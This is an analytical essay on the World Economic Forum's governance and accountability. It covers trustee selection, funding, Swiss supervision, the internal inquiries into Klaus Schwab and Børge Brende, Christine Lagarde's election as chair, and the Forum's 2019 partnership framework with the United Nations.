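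Since his departure the trustees have chosen their own leaders. In August 2025 the board elected Fink and Hoffmann as interim co-chairs, having concluded that the organisation "must evolve toward a more institutional model" (World Economic Forum, 2025). Blick's *Hinter den Kulissen tobt ein Nachfolgestreit* reports that by March 2026 Fink had quietly had "ad interim" removed from his title, and that a spokesman confirmed the co-chairs were no longer provisional.

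Blick's *Machtkampf ums WEF* reports that Schwab fears the Forum is becoming a "business-dominated platform". His concern about the co-chairs is reasonable, since both have responsibilities at large companies, but business already held more than half the seats on the board he picked.

Moving the choice of trustees from a founder to a board is an improvement, because any of the board's 28 members can be outvoted, unlike a founder who decides alone. But insiders still make the choice, and neither the affected public nor the governments whose ministers attend the Forum's meetings have a vote.

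### Who pays

The Forum took in 439.9 million Swiss francs in the year to June 2024, according to annual report figures that Schütz reproduces. Revenue fell from 367 million in 2020 to 315.5 million in 2021, during the pandemic, then grew by 39% over the next three years. The Forum divides this income into partnership and membership, fees, direct funding and other sources.

The partners are mainly companies. In the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), Zwinggi reports a record 973 partners, up 5% in a year. Dividing the 2024 revenue by this figure gives roughly 450,000 francs per partner, but this is only a rough guide because the two numbers come from different years and partners don't supply all the income.

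At that average, each partner provides about a thousandth of the revenue, so the Forum would lose little if one company left in protest. Partners have power over it mostly as a group, or if they pay far more than the average. For example, Schütz writes that the Forum could not ignore the allegations about its workplace that the Wall Street Journal published in 2024, partly because its sponsors, especially the American ones, were nervous. Grant and Keohane call this kind of pressure fiscal accountability, and here it pushed the Forum to examine its own conduct. Sponsors have less reason to push when the Forum's conduct suits them, as it might if the programme were too friendly to business.

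People can also take part without paying. The Austrian Parliament describes the participants in Davos as leading figures from politics, business, science and society, numerous journalists, and paying members. A minister or a scientist may therefore be invited because of their position. But the Forum can decide not to invite these guests again, and they lack the leverage of partners, who can at least withdraw their fees.

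Swiss taxpayers also support the Forum through its tax exemption and the protection of its annual meeting. Swissinfo's *Switzerland renews support for WEF for 2025-2027* reports that parliament approved up to 7.65 million francs over three years towards security costs, along with up to 5,000 military personnel. The money averages at most 2.55 million francs a year, which is tiny compared with the Forum's revenue, but both chambers had to vote on it, so elected politicians regularly decide whether the meeting deserves public support.

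### What outsiders can see and where they can complain

The Forum publishes an annual report that lists its revenue, trustees and managers. The revenue categories show that partnerships bring in money, but not what any single company pays or gets in return, so an outsider can't use them to check whether the biggest payers get more speaking slots.

Pay is a good test of the Forum's openness because the Forum is a tax-exempt charity. Since January 2023, the Swiss Civil Code has required foundations to disclose the pay of their boards and managers to their supervisor, but not to the public, as the supervisor explains in the Eidgenössische Stiftungsaufsicht's *Merkblatt Offenlegung von Vergütungen an Stiftungsrat und Geschäftsleitung* (2024).

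The public learned about individual salaries from American tax filings. Eleven of the Forum's 20 top managers received more than $900,000 in 2023/24, and Børge Brende, then chief executive, received over $1.9 million, up from $1.6 million the year before. These figures come from Blick's *WEF-Chef verdient 1,5 Millionen Franken*, which relays a report in the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag. A spokesman said the Forum sets pay using Swiss benchmark data from outside experts. In February 2026 the supervisor was examining the pay and had not reached a final view.

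According to The Swiss Times' *Foundation supervisory authority wants WEF to comment on allegations* (2024), the supervisor learned of the 2024 workplace allegations from a journalist's inquiry and then asked the Forum for a statement. Because it oversees thousands of foundations, it relies heavily on what they report about themselves.

Even Schwab has had trouble getting a complaint heard. In the spring of 2026 he asked the supervisor for a general review of whether the Forum was keeping to its purpose, statutes and rules. He objected that the co-chairs also had duties to Roche and BlackRock, and he wanted an independent chair without conflicts of interest. A spokesman for the supervisor answered that people may profit professionally from contacts made through a foundation, as long as the chair acts in the foundation's interest (cash reported the exchange in *Klaus Schwab stellt WEF-Spitze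 um Roche-Erbe André Hoffmann und Blackrock-Chef Larry Fink*). Blick reports that the supervisor has also said a founder who withdraws from his foundation loses his right to complain.

That answer makes sense for a body that protects a foundation's assets. A participant worried about agendas would have other questions, such as whether a chair who runs the asset manager BlackRock should have a say in which financial questions world leaders discuss. A chair could believe that a programme served the Forum and still favour questions that interest his own industry.

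Swiss members of parliament can also formally question their government about the supervision of the Forum, and in 2025 it had to answer such a question from a member named Roduit. Legislators in other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil, can raise the matter at home, but the Swiss government has no duty to reply to them.

### Who can remove a trustee

The Forum's organisational rules limit trustees to three terms of three years, which lets the board replace them without anyone having to accuse them of wrongdoing. According to Bilanz's *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026), six trustees, about a fifth of the board, have served for ten years or more. One of them is Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank and the favourite to become the next chair, who joined the board's predecessor in 2008.

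The Forum fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity on this point because it ignores its own term limits. The board is responsible for enforcing those limits, and its members benefit when it doesn't. Long service may still have done no harm, and experienced trustees might supervise better than newcomers.

Outside the board, the supervisor has the strongest powers. It can revoke a foundation's decisions and, as a last resort, dissolve the foundation, although The Swiss Times notes that such cases are rare. It can also appoint an administrator, as it did at the Jörg G. Bucherer Foundation in 2025. A foundation can challenge such an appointment in court, as one did against a cantonal supervisor in *Einsetzung eines Sachwalters* (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2024). Trustees who neglect their duties badly enough can therefore lose control of their foundation.

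The supervisor is unlikely to dissolve the Forum. In 2025 it announced the dissolution of the Swiss branch of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, but that branch was inactive and had never deposited its starting capital. Closing a working organisation with nearly a thousand partners would be much harder to justify.

The supervisor has more influence when the Forum wants to change its own structure. In early 2025 the supervisor raised twelve reservations about a plan to reorganise the board, according to Schütz. One serious reservation was about a proposal to put Brende, the chief executive, on the governance committee, where he would have helped oversee his own work. The supervisor has also demanded a smaller board. Fink and Hoffmann proposed one in June 2026, but the trustees rejected it.

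There are respectable reasons for resisting. As Bilanz describes it, the proposal would have concentrated power in fewer hands, and a large board has room for people from more countries and professions. But a board of 28 busy people may leave the real work to a few of them. Whichever side is right, the trustees were able to reject a change that would have cost some of them their seats, even though the supervisor favoured it.

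Nobody else outside the Forum has comparable power over it. The Swiss government can cancel its privileges, parliament can refuse to pay for security, and partners can stop paying. These steps would hurt the Forum but would not remove a trustee. A trustee's employer may have had more power over that trustee's seat than any of them, at least while Schwab removed trustees who lost their jobs.

### Whether a meeting needs this much checking

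The case for leaving the Forum alone begins with people's freedom to hold a meeting without the world's permission, and a president's freedom to accept an invitation to it. The Forum can't tax or regulate anyone. Partners may leave when they like, and they can see its overall finances in the published accounts before they decide.

In the annual report, Zwinggi argues that the world often lacks trust and sustained dialogue more than it lacks expertise. He says nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries attended the 2026 meeting, which suggests that many of them find it useful. Schütz credits Schwab with arranging the May 2025 trade talks in Geneva between the United States and China. If that's right, he performed a real service that an elected assembly might well have been too slow or too divided to provide.

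This argument is a good defence of the Forum's right to hold its meetings, but a less convincing reason to give it tax relief and military protection, which most private clubs don't get. Switzerland justifies the Forum's status partly by the public interest it serves, so the public can fairly ask it to publish more than a private club's accounts.

The freedom to leave also protects only those who were invited. A company that dislikes the programme can withhold its fee, but a nurse whose hospital buys an AI system that its director heard about in Davos has no fee to withhold. The Forum's influence can reach people who have never heard of it. For about four decades, for example, it published a report comparing countries' competitiveness. No government had to follow the report, but a finance minister hoping to attract investors had good reason to care about a poor result.

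An agenda can have a similar effect. AI governance was one of the Forum's subjects in 2025–2026. If a session on AI in hospitals covers only how quickly to introduce it, participants may never discuss keeping it out of some decisions, even though nobody has argued against doing so.

A convener still needs lighter checks than a regulator. Publishing what each partner pays and how the Forum chooses its speakers and subjects would be more proportionate than holding worldwide elections for trustees. Some partners would dislike it, but outsiders could then check whether money buys a place on the programme.

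## How the Forum investigated its own leaders

Between 2024 and 2026 the Forum commissioned two inquiries by outside lawyers, the second into its founder, and then a review of its chief executive's contacts with a sex offender. The founder and chief executive had both left by March 2026. How an institution handles complaints against its leaders is a better test of its accountability than its statutes are. Applying Bovens's conditions means asking who received the information, who could question the accused, and who could impose consequences.

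### The first inquiry

On 29 June 2024 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the Forum by Ramachandran and Safdar (2024), *Behind Davos, Claims of a Toxic Workplace*. The reporters had interviewed more than 80 current and former employees, according to Law in Action's *Elites and Those Who Work for Them*. They described an atmosphere hostile to women and Black people, and some staff alleged sexual harassment or discrimination over race or pregnancy.

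The World Economic Forum (2024) replied that the article contained "significant inaccuracies and unsubstantiated speculation" and that the Forum upheld the highest standards of governance. It rejected the allegations publicly before anyone independent had examined them, but within three weeks its board had hired lawyers to look into the workplace.

Homburger, a Zurich law firm, led the inquiry with Covington & Burling of Washington. After eight months the Forum announced that the firms had found no legal violations and had not substantiated the allegations against Schwab. A Financial Times article, republished by Swissinfo as *The Davos set in decline*, adds that the inquiry revealed widespread frustration with the Forum's leadership. Even Schütz, Schwab's defender, accepts that some of the complaints were justified and that the Forum had not always responded severely enough.

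A special committee of four trustees kept the report from the rest of the board for fear of leaks. Schwab didn't see it either. The fear was reasonable, since people had repeatedly passed internal information to the Wall Street Journal. But most trustees and the staff who had complained had to rely on the committee's account of what the lawyers had found, so hardly anybody could question the result.

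The consequences are also hard to connect to the findings. Two senior managers, Jeremy Jurgens and Saadia Zahidi, lost their positions in a reorganisation, but Schütz doesn't link either to the complaints. The board assigned the reorganisation to Børge Brende, the chief executive, whom Schütz considers mainly responsible for the Forum's failings in handling complaints.

### The letter of April 2025

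On 16 April 2025, the trustees received a nine-page email from people who described themselves as current and former employees. The writers made eleven accusations, several about spending by Schwab and his wife, Hilde. They threatened to publish their documentation unless Schwab gave "a meaningful response and clear accountability", including his resignation, by 23 April.

Thomas Buberl, the head of the insurer AXA, chaired the trustees' audit and risk committee. About 33 hours after the email arrived, he told the board that his committee had decided on a new investigation and had hired Homburger again. Schwab gave Buberl 24 hours to withdraw the investigation and filed a criminal complaint against the unknown writers. Schwab resigned on the Saturday evening, and on Easter Sunday the board formally approved the inquiry without hearing his side.

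Schütz calls the letter blackmail and thinks Buberl should have spoken to Schwab before acting. He concedes that lawyers would have considered such a conversation improper. They would have been right, because an accused chairman shouldn't help decide whether anyone investigates him. The writers may have thought they had little choice but to make the threat. The first inquiry had ended with a report that most trustees never read, so another confidential complaint must have seemed unlikely to work.

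By Bovens's conditions, though, this happened in the wrong order. Schwab lost his position before the investigators had gathered their evidence and before he had answered the accusations to the people entitled to judge them. He resigned under heavy pressure, so nobody had to decide whether he deserved to go.

### Different accounts of the second inquiry

According to Swissinfo, investigators in the second inquiry went through more than 100,000 emails and 65,000 other documents, and questioned 59 current and former staff in 86 interviews. They also reviewed 45,000 lines of the Schwabs' expenses. The trustees received a confidential 37-page report in early August 2025. One person who spoke to both inquiries said that the first had felt like an accusation, while in the second the lawyers promised anonymity and protection from retaliation. If other witnesses felt the same, the first inquiry's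 failure to substantiate the allegations is only weak evidence against them.

Somebody leaked preliminary findings to the press in July. *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab and his wife cashed in* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that investigators questioned roughly $1.1 million of travel expenses for Schwab and his wife. They also found that the Forum had paid for 14 hotel massages, about half of which Schwab later repaid. Schwab denied wrongdoing, said he had always told his assistants to bill him for massages, and promised to repay anything the inquiry found to be personal.

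On 15 August the World Economic Forum announced that its board had found no evidence of "material wrongdoing" by Schwab or of any misconduct by his wife. The board regretted "the public scrutiny" that came before the investigation ended. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which the investigating lawyers had given the board much harsher findings. Statement's *Klaus Schwab Wants to Force His Way Back into the World Economic* and the Brazilian business site NeoFeed relay that report.

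The accounts differ on every main subject:

| Subject | Final report, according to the Financial Times (Swissinfo) | Public statement of August 2025 (World Economic Forum) | Lawyers' documents, according to the Wall Street Journal (NeoFeed, Statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Travel was expensive but had a business reason; under 5,000 francs of private costs wrongly billed over 13 years | "Minor irregularities" | Unreimbursed private luxury travel, misuse of Forum funds, Forum cars used on holiday |
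| Treatment of staff | Claims of sexual harassment and age discrimination dismissed; poor treatment unsubstantiated, though management was weak | Some employees felt they "had not been treated to their satisfaction" | "Systemic harassment", public humiliation, and discrimination over age and pregnancy |
| Country rankings | A procedural matter | Not mentioned | Schwab delayed an improvement in Britain's ranking and, in 2022, the publication of a report |

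Part of the gap over money may come from different views of Hilde Schwab's role. Many of the travel expenses were for first-class tickets on Forum business, and the investigators objected that she had no formal role there and was only accompanying her husband. The board's statement describes her as having supported the Forum for over five decades without pay. Anyone who accepts that description can treat her tickets as a cost of the Forum's work, and might no longer find most of the same $1.1 million suspicious.

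Lazarus reports that about $63,000 went on travel to places such as Venice, Miami and the Seychelles, with little or no evidence of a link to the Forum. The tax consultancy BDO, by contrast, found less than 5,000 francs in private costs that the Schwabs had wrongly billed. BDO judged that nobody had concealed these errors, but the investigators couldn't establish whether there had been more. The lawyers had also heard claims about gifts of Russian tea sets and Tiffany cufflinks. Because the Forum kept no formal inventory of gifts, the lawyers could not verify these claims and Schwab could not easily disprove them.

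The public statement clearing Schwab was also part of his settlement with the board, which included a pension provision. At the time, Schwab had started a civil suit that named the Forum, and the annual meeting was five months away. A trustee told the Financial Times that, once the report turned out to contain so little, "it was obvious we had to do a deal and move on". According to NeoFeed's account of the Wall Street Journal report, Schwab also asked the board to keep some of the most relevant findings private, and some trustees disagreed. The statement may be accurate, but it isn't an independent summary of the evidence because Schwab negotiated it.

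The contradiction over staff is the most serious, and outsiders can't resolve it without reading the final report. Statement says the lawyers presented their harsher findings between June and August 2025, so some may have been interim views that the final report dropped. Or the final report may be harsher than the parts the Financial Times saw.

There is a good reason not to publish the investigation's findings in full, because witnesses were promised anonymity and colleagues might recognise them. The Forum could still publish a version with names and identifying details removed. Without one, even careful news agencies have described the outcome wrongly. In December 2026, *Outgoing ECB head Christine Lagarde named World Economic Forum chief*, an agency report in The Straits Times, said an independent investigation had cleared Schwab "of any wrongdoing". It was the board that cleared him,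 and only of material wrongdoing.

Schwab also complained about the process. He gave the investigators an interview date in July, and they told him he could respond to a draft of the report. Bloomberg's *WEF Spat Heats Up as Schwab Denies Misconduct* reports that newspapers were describing the findings before he had seen a draft. "I feel deceived", he said. Bovens's second condition is partly meant to let the accused answer the case against him before anyone judges it.

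The board had said that it alone would assess the investigation's results, but it was not well placed to do so either. Schwab had chosen most of its members, some had since fallen out with him, and his lawsuit gave them all a reason to end the matter quickly. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the interim chairman, left immediately after the settlement and complained in a letter of a toxic work environment.

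### The competitiveness rankings

A private trip at the Forum's expense mainly harms the Forum, but interference with its country rankings would also have misled governments and investors. The allegation of interference therefore matters most to whether people should trust the Forum as a convener.

The dispute began with a new ranking method, which Schwab had wanted in order to reflect how ready countries were for digital technology. It would have put India 77th instead of 40th in the 2017–18 edition and raised Britain from seventh to second. According to the leaked findings, Schwab emailed the managing director, Richard Samans, asking him to withhold the report to avoid straining relations with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. He also advised against improving Britain's place because Brexit supporters might use the result. The Forum published the report with India 40th and Britain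 eighth, each one place lower than before.

Schwab said he could refute all the accusations. The final report, as Swissinfo describes it, gives a more innocent reason for part of his conduct. The new method moved a country 37 places, and he worried that such a sudden shift would look arbitrary, so he went back to the old method and added an annex explaining the change. That's a defensible way to handle so large a shift. His concern about Brexit, also recorded in the report, is harder to defend, because how campaigners might use a ranking has no bearing on whether it's correct.

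The other allegation is that in 2022 Schwab showed an unpublished draft to a senior official from a Southeast Asian country that had fallen in the ranking, then had publication delayed. That edition never appeared. The Forum attributed this to uncertainty caused by the pandemic, and Schütz likewise says that Covid had distorted the figures. The allegation and the explanation could both be true, since a real problem with the data could also be a convenient reason to spare a government embarrassment.

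The Forum depends on heads of government accepting its invitations, so it had a standing conflict of interest in grading their countries. An independent editor for the rankings might have limited that conflict. The August 2025 statement did not mention the rankings, and readers who had relied on them got no official account of what had happened.

### Schwab's attempt to return

According to Ghosh of Reuters, the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report also said that Schwab was planning to return as an adviser, with a say in appointing the Forum's future leaders. He had written to trustees demanding, among other things, access to offices and payment of at least half of his private legal costs, and had threatened some of them with legal action. His representative declined to comment.

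Schwab reportedly agreed in the settlement to take no active role in the Forum again, in return for a pension payment of about $7 million. He can cite the vague statement both sides agreed on as proof that he did nothing wrong and should be welcome back. The trustees can't easily use the investigation's findings to answer him, because they chose not to publish them.

### Brende and the Epstein files

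Brende left the Forum ten months after Schwab. In early 2026 the US Justice Department released millions of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution. Brende's name appeared in them dozens of times, which doesn't in itself imply wrongdoing. In Gulf News' *Davos forum CEO Brende resigns after Epstein links revealed*, he said that he had attended one dinner with Epstein in 2018 and two in 2019, and had exchanged a few emails and text messages with him. He was already running the Forum then. He said he had known nothing of Epstein's crimes and regretted not looking into his history.

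The Forum commissioned an independent review in February and announced the result on the 26th, the day Brende resigned. The reviewers had "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed". In the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026), the co-chairs thanked Brende for his "significant contributions" and said they respected his decision to resign.

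Brende also had to answer to Norway's parliament because he had been the country's foreign minister. At the end of September 2026 it opened public hearings on Epstein's links to Norwegian politicians and diplomats, and Brende admitted that he had lied about meeting Epstein, according to IBTimes UK's *Norway Opens Epstein Hearings as Parliament Examines Documented Links to Politicians* (2026). The admission doesn't prove that he misled the Forum's reviewers, who may have known about the lie, but the phrase "no additional concerns" did not reveal it. The parliament had no power over his job in Geneva, which he had already given up, but it questioned him in public.

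### Whether the board or the press did the work

The case that the system worked is stronger than the Forum's critics usually admit. Klaus Schwab, the founder, had picked his own trustees, yet he left within four days of a complaint, and the chief executive left the next year. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited in the Daily Signal's *Here's Why the World Economic Forum Is Investigating Its Own Founder*, Schwab asked the board not to investigate, but it went ahead anyway. The trustees paid for a thorough inquiry and accepted a result that some of them hadn't expected, when many family businesses would have protected their leaders.

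The trustees never opened an inquiry on their own initiative. The first inquiry followed a newspaper article, the second followed a letter whose writers threatened to go public, and the review of Brende came after a foreign government released files. One person close to the board told the Financial Times that nobody had kept Schwab in check and that many trustees held their seats as a reward. Most of the board did not know that Schwab had considered moving the headquarters to Dubai.

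The Forum did have an internal control on spending. Schütz says that Schwab's assistant listed the couple's private expenses every six months and sent the list to the audit department, which was formally under Buberl's committee. He offers this as a defence of Schwab, but it's awkward for the board whether or not the expenses were proper. The auditors had years to notice any improper ones, and if there were none, the committee could have answered much of the letter quickly by checking its own records.

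The press doesn't deserve all the credit, because journalists depended on employees who took risks by talking to them and on leaks that each side could time to suit itself. Publicity could force the board to act, but journalists couldn't compel the board or anyone else to explain what had happened. After two years of good reporting, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal still give accounts of the same investigation that are difficult to reconcile.

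Both views give too little weight to how the two men left. Schwab resigned before an inquiry that later cleared him of anything material, and Brende resigned after a review that reported nothing new. The board never said that either man had to leave because he had broken a rule. Their departures show that bad publicity can end a career at the Forum, which is the reputational mechanism Grant and Keohane describe. But the next chief executive can't learn from them which conduct the board will punish, and a leader who avoids publicity may have little to fear.

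### The trustees and their next chair

In the summer of 2026 the trustees did stand up to their leaders, over the size of the board. Schwab had announced a change to the statutes in May 2024, meant to make the board more professional by dividing its work among four committees. Bilanz's *WEF* (2026), also by Schütz, says that after Schwab left, the six-member Governing Board used it to pursue a much bigger change. The new board would have consisted mainly of members of the Governing Board and of the audit and risk committee, most of them heads of companies.

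The co-chairs, Larry Fink and André Hoffmann, called an extra meeting for 29 June, but the other trustees refused, which prevented a board on which company heads would have been even more dominant. Until then, most of these trustees had watched the campaign against Schwab without intervening. This time all of Bovens's conditions were met, because the trustees knew what their leaders proposed, could argue with them and could stop them. By August, Bilanz was reporting that Hoffmann wanted to strengthen the board instead.

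Almost all of the 28 trustees came to the Forum's headquarters on 18 August for their annual meeting. The Forum issued no press release afterwards, but unnamed sources told the newspaper NZZ that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), had thanked her colleagues for their confidence and was "ready to serve", according to *ECB head Christine Lagarde ready to serve WEF report says* (Rennolds, 2026). A source in Bloomberg's *Lagarde Is Still Being Pursued by the WEF for Its Top Job* said she first wanted to be sure the Forum's dispute with Schwab was over. A spokesperson said the Forum doesn't comment on confidential board meetings.

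On 4 December the board voted unanimously to offer her the chair. She leaves the ECB on 7 February 2027 and is expected to start at the Forum in the second half of March. She is well qualified, having run both the IMF and the ECB. Her background in public office should also ease the worry that two company leaders are in charge.

The Korea Times' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026) also calls her a "consummate insider". According to Schütz, Schwab had first chosen her to succeed him in 2020, but her appointment to the ECB prevented it. Bilanz's *WEF* (2026), an October book extract, says the two agreed on a new timetable on 14 April 2025, two days before the anonymous letter. The trustees have therefore removed Schwab from the succession but kept his candidate.

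Lagarde has been a trustee since 2008, according to Fakti.bg's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of the World Economic Forum*, and is one of several trustees who have exceeded the Forum's term limits. The National, citing Bloomberg, reports that trustees were expected to prepare a change to the term limit. Changing the rule openly is better than ignoring it, as the board has done until now. But a term limit does little to constrain the board if the board can change it to suit a favoured candidate. The Forum says the vote followed its statutes and regulations, according to Qazinform's *Christine Lagarde offered position of World Economic Forum chair*.

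One outside body, the ECB's Ethics Committee, has a say, because the starting date depends on its assessment. The committee's job is to protect the central bank, so it has no reason to ask whether the Forum chose well.

Lagarde also sat on the board that received Homburger's report and kept it confidential. As chair, she could press the trustees to publish a version that protects the witnesses. Publishing it would settle much of the argument about what the lawyers found, but would probably restart the quarrel with Schwab that she reportedly wanted resolved before she took the job.

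## The Forum's partnership with the United Nations

The Forum has spent years promoting a larger role for companies in the work of the United Nations (UN), which governments created and control. The two organisations have had a formal partnership since 2019. The partnership is a useful precedent for AI because many proposals for governing AI also combine the authority of states with the knowledge of companies.

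### The Global Redesign Initiative

The thinking behind the partnership dates from the financial crisis of 2008, which governments had failed to prevent. In 2009 the Forum started an 18-month project called the Global Redesign Initiative, led by Klaus Schwab and two colleagues. About 700 people from companies, governments, universities, charities and entertainment took part in some 40 councils. The Forum published the results in a 600-page report, *Everybody's Business* (2010).

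Its main proposal was that companies, governments and civil society groups that shared an approach to a global problem could form a coalition and start work without waiting for all governments to agree. The UN could join the coalition, defer to it, or give its work legal standing afterwards. Intergovernmental law and institutions would remain "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component" of the system.

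To reduce plastic in the oceans, for example, governments could negotiate a treaty, which many would then need their parliaments to approve. Under the Forum's method, a few drinks companies, a dozen governments and a conservation charity could agree on a recycling target and begin next month. That would be much faster, but a fishing country outside the coalition would have no say in the target.

Harris Gleckman, a sociologist who worked for the UN for 20 years, has studied the initiative closely and opposes it. In *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"* (2013), an article for the Carnegie Council, he explained how it would change the UN. Companies and other outside groups would hold parallel sessions during the annual meetings of UN agencies such as the World Health Organization, so governments could learn which policies companies were likely to take seriously. UN staff would host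 some coalitions and join others. Companies would also pay for UN projects that suited their long-term interests. Almost none of these changes would require a formal vote by a UN governing body.

The report also called for stronger intergovernmental rules and institutions. But Gleckman found only one new legal framework in it, for an oceans version of Interpol, and no larger mandate for any institution except the International Monetary Fund. This suggests that much more thought went into involving companies than into strengthening cooperation between governments.

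### What the two sides signed in 2019

On 13 June 2019 the UN and the Forum signed a short agreement, the *United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda*. The 2030 Agenda is a plan that governments adopted in 2015, with 17 goals on subjects such as poverty, health and climate. The plan was already going badly when the agreement was signed. According to a study reported by Inter Press Service (2019), half of the world's countries were not on track to end extreme poverty.

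Amina Mohammed signed the partnership agreement for the UN and Børge Brende signed for the Forum, while their superiors, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Schwab, looked on. People often name Guterres and Schwab as the signatories, a mistake the World Economic Forum (2019) encouraged by announcing a signing "between" the two men.

The framework covers six areas:

| Area | Main aims |
|---|---|
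| Financing | Steer more investment towards the UN's goals, especially in the poorest countries |
| Climate change | Get companies to make public, measurable commitments to carbon neutrality by 2050 |
| Health | Support universal health coverage and tackle threats such as drug-resistant infections |
| Digital cooperation | Advance analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance, and retrain workers |
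| Gender equality | Promote women's part in decision-making and equal pay for work of equal value |
| Education and skills | Match education to a changing labour market and bring AI into it |

The only mention of AI is under education, although standards for digital governance could easily cover AI too. The UN has since set up its own bodies for AI.

The practical commitments are modest. The Forum would invite the Secretary-General to give a keynote speech in Davos, and his deputy and the heads of UN agencies to its other meetings. The UN would consider connecting its coordinators in each country with the Global Shapers, the Forum's network of young people. Both organisations would publicise the six areas, and their leaders would meet once a year to review the partnership. The Forum told the press that leaders across the UN "will engage in and utilize" its platforms, but under the text, they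 would only be invited.

The framework is not a treaty, and the two sides did not intend it to be legally binding. It gives the Forum no vote or seat in any UN body. Each side pays its own costs, and they would need a separate agreement to exchange confidential information.

Oversight is the weakest part of the partnership. The Forum and the UN wrote that its success depends partly on a strong mechanism for accountability, but the only mechanism they created is meetings with each other. Neither has to publish the annual review or present it to the UN's member states. By Bovens's definition, they are not accountable for the partnership, because the framework gives no outsider the right to question them.

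A year earlier, the UN had signed a framework of the same name with the World Bank and announced it on its website in *UN-World Bank Group Sign a Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda* (2018). But soon after the Forum agreement was signed, Gleckman could find no copy of it on the UN's website, only a picture of the pen, he wrote in openDemocracy's *How the United Nations is quietly being turned into a public-private partnership*. The UN had more to explain about this agreement because the Forum is private, whereas governments own the World Bank.

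### The open letter

On 25 September 2019, campaign groups published an open letter asking Guterres to end the partnership. FIAN International, which campaigns for the right to food, started the letter. Friends of the Earth International was among the signatories, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Groups Denounce UN-WEF Agreement That Entrenches Corporate Interests* (2019).

Counts of the signatories differ, mainly because groups kept signing. The organisers reported 240 civil society organisations and 40 international networks in their first press release. ESCR-Net's *Corporate Capture of Global Governance* reproduces that release but gives its own total of 289 organisations, plus 27 individuals. A later release, which Baby Milk Action published as executives were flying to Davos, gave the figures as more than 400 organisations and 40 networks.

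The signatories objected that the framework would give multinational companies "preferential and deferential access" to the UN. They expected company leaders to become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments, privately recommending profitable solutions. They also saw a conflict of interest, because governments were then negotiating a UN treaty to regulate business. They wanted the UN to consult the communities most affected by its work, and to treat people defending their rights differently from companies defending their profits.

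Some of this criticism overstates what the framework does. The signatories claimed that it would "permanently" associate the UN with multinational companies, but it binds neither the UN nor the Forum. It also doesn't give any executive a right to meet a UN official. The signatories called the framework fundamentally at odds with the UN Charter, but they didn't cite an article that it breaks.

The prediction about whisper advisors is more plausible, because officials at the Forum's meetings will talk to whomever the Forum has invited. In September 2026, for example, the Forum held meetings in New York alongside the UN General Assembly. According to *World Economic Forum's Sustainable Development Impact Meetings 2026 Convene 1,000 Leaders* (2026), a Forum release, the participants included 600 business executives, 100 top officials from governments and international organisations, and more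 than 100 civil society leaders. Civil society leaders could speak to officials there too, but they were competing for officials' time with nearly six times as many executives.

In a July 2019 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New UN-World Economic Forum agreement gives multinationals influence* (2019), Gleckman also argued that the framework narrows the goals that governments had negotiated. This criticism is fair for education, where most of the text concerns skills for work, but less fair for health, where the text includes universal coverage, which benefits people regardless of their value to employers.

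### Who chooses, who must act and who pays for failure

*Multi-stakeholder Governance* (2016) sets out Gleckman's broader objections to multistakeholder governance in general. The first concerns who chooses the participants. Every member government can attend a UN negotiation and choose its own delegates, whereas the Forum's staff chose all the members of its Global Agenda Councils, the expert groups that grew out of the redesign initiative. Gleckman thinks conveners tend to choose people who will probably agree with them and leave out people the outcome is likely to hurt. The participants then define the problem, and a narrow definition can make a market solution look like the best one.

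He also objects that members of a multistakeholder group don't have to act on what they agree, and can leave whenever they like. Governments that reach an agreement, by contrast, usually commit money or instruct an international body to carry it out.

There are also no settled rules that make companies in these partnerships liable if things go wrong. Suppose a company joins a UN coalition and promises to connect rural schools to the internet, then changes its strategy and pulls out. A ministry with a contract could sue, but one relying only on the coalition could not, and its schools would be left without internet. In his 2013 article, Gleckman adds that the UN gets the blame when such a project fails, while the company benefits if it succeeds.

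These are real weaknesses, but multilateral bodies share some of them. Governments also break promises, often without penalty. They hold the seats at UN negotiations, and some of them are undemocratic, so a fishing community under a dictatorship may be no better represented there than at a Forum meeting. Gleckman's comparison works best for people whose governments speak for them at the UN but whom no convener would think to invite.

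### The case for bringing companies in

The UN needs companies for their equipment, expertise and money. Nobody can clean up steelmaking or shipping without the firms that own the furnaces and ships, and the engineers who understand them mostly work for those firms. Gleckman himself wrote in 2013 that the UN's budget had been basically flat for 20 years while the demands on it had risen sharply.

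Treaties are also slow, and governments are making fewer of them. The Carnegie Council's *Will Global Voluntarism Supersede Rule of Law?* (2013), which is critical of the trend, cites the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, where governments abandoned a binding agreement for a voluntary accord. The Forum still reasons this way. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports the Forum's finding that cooperation is shifting to smaller, more agile coalitions as big institutions stall. In the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), Brende wrote that companies will increasingly need to develop solutions alongside governments. If the alternative to a voluntary coalition is no action, insisting on a treaty mostly hurts the people who needed help.

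Even critics of multistakeholder bodies accept that some have achieved results. Gleckman credits the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, with transforming a significant part of the world timber market. He also acknowledges that the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has raised considerable new money. Governments also remain free to ignore what multistakeholder bodies recommend.

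Governments are free to refuse a coalition's advice, but that freedom is more useful to large countries than to small ones. Gleckman argues that once a coalition of leading companies and governments announces that it will solve a problem, governments at the UN are unlikely to take it on themselves. A large country can start a rival effort, but a small one that refuses the coalition's advice can't easily get the UN to take the problem up again.

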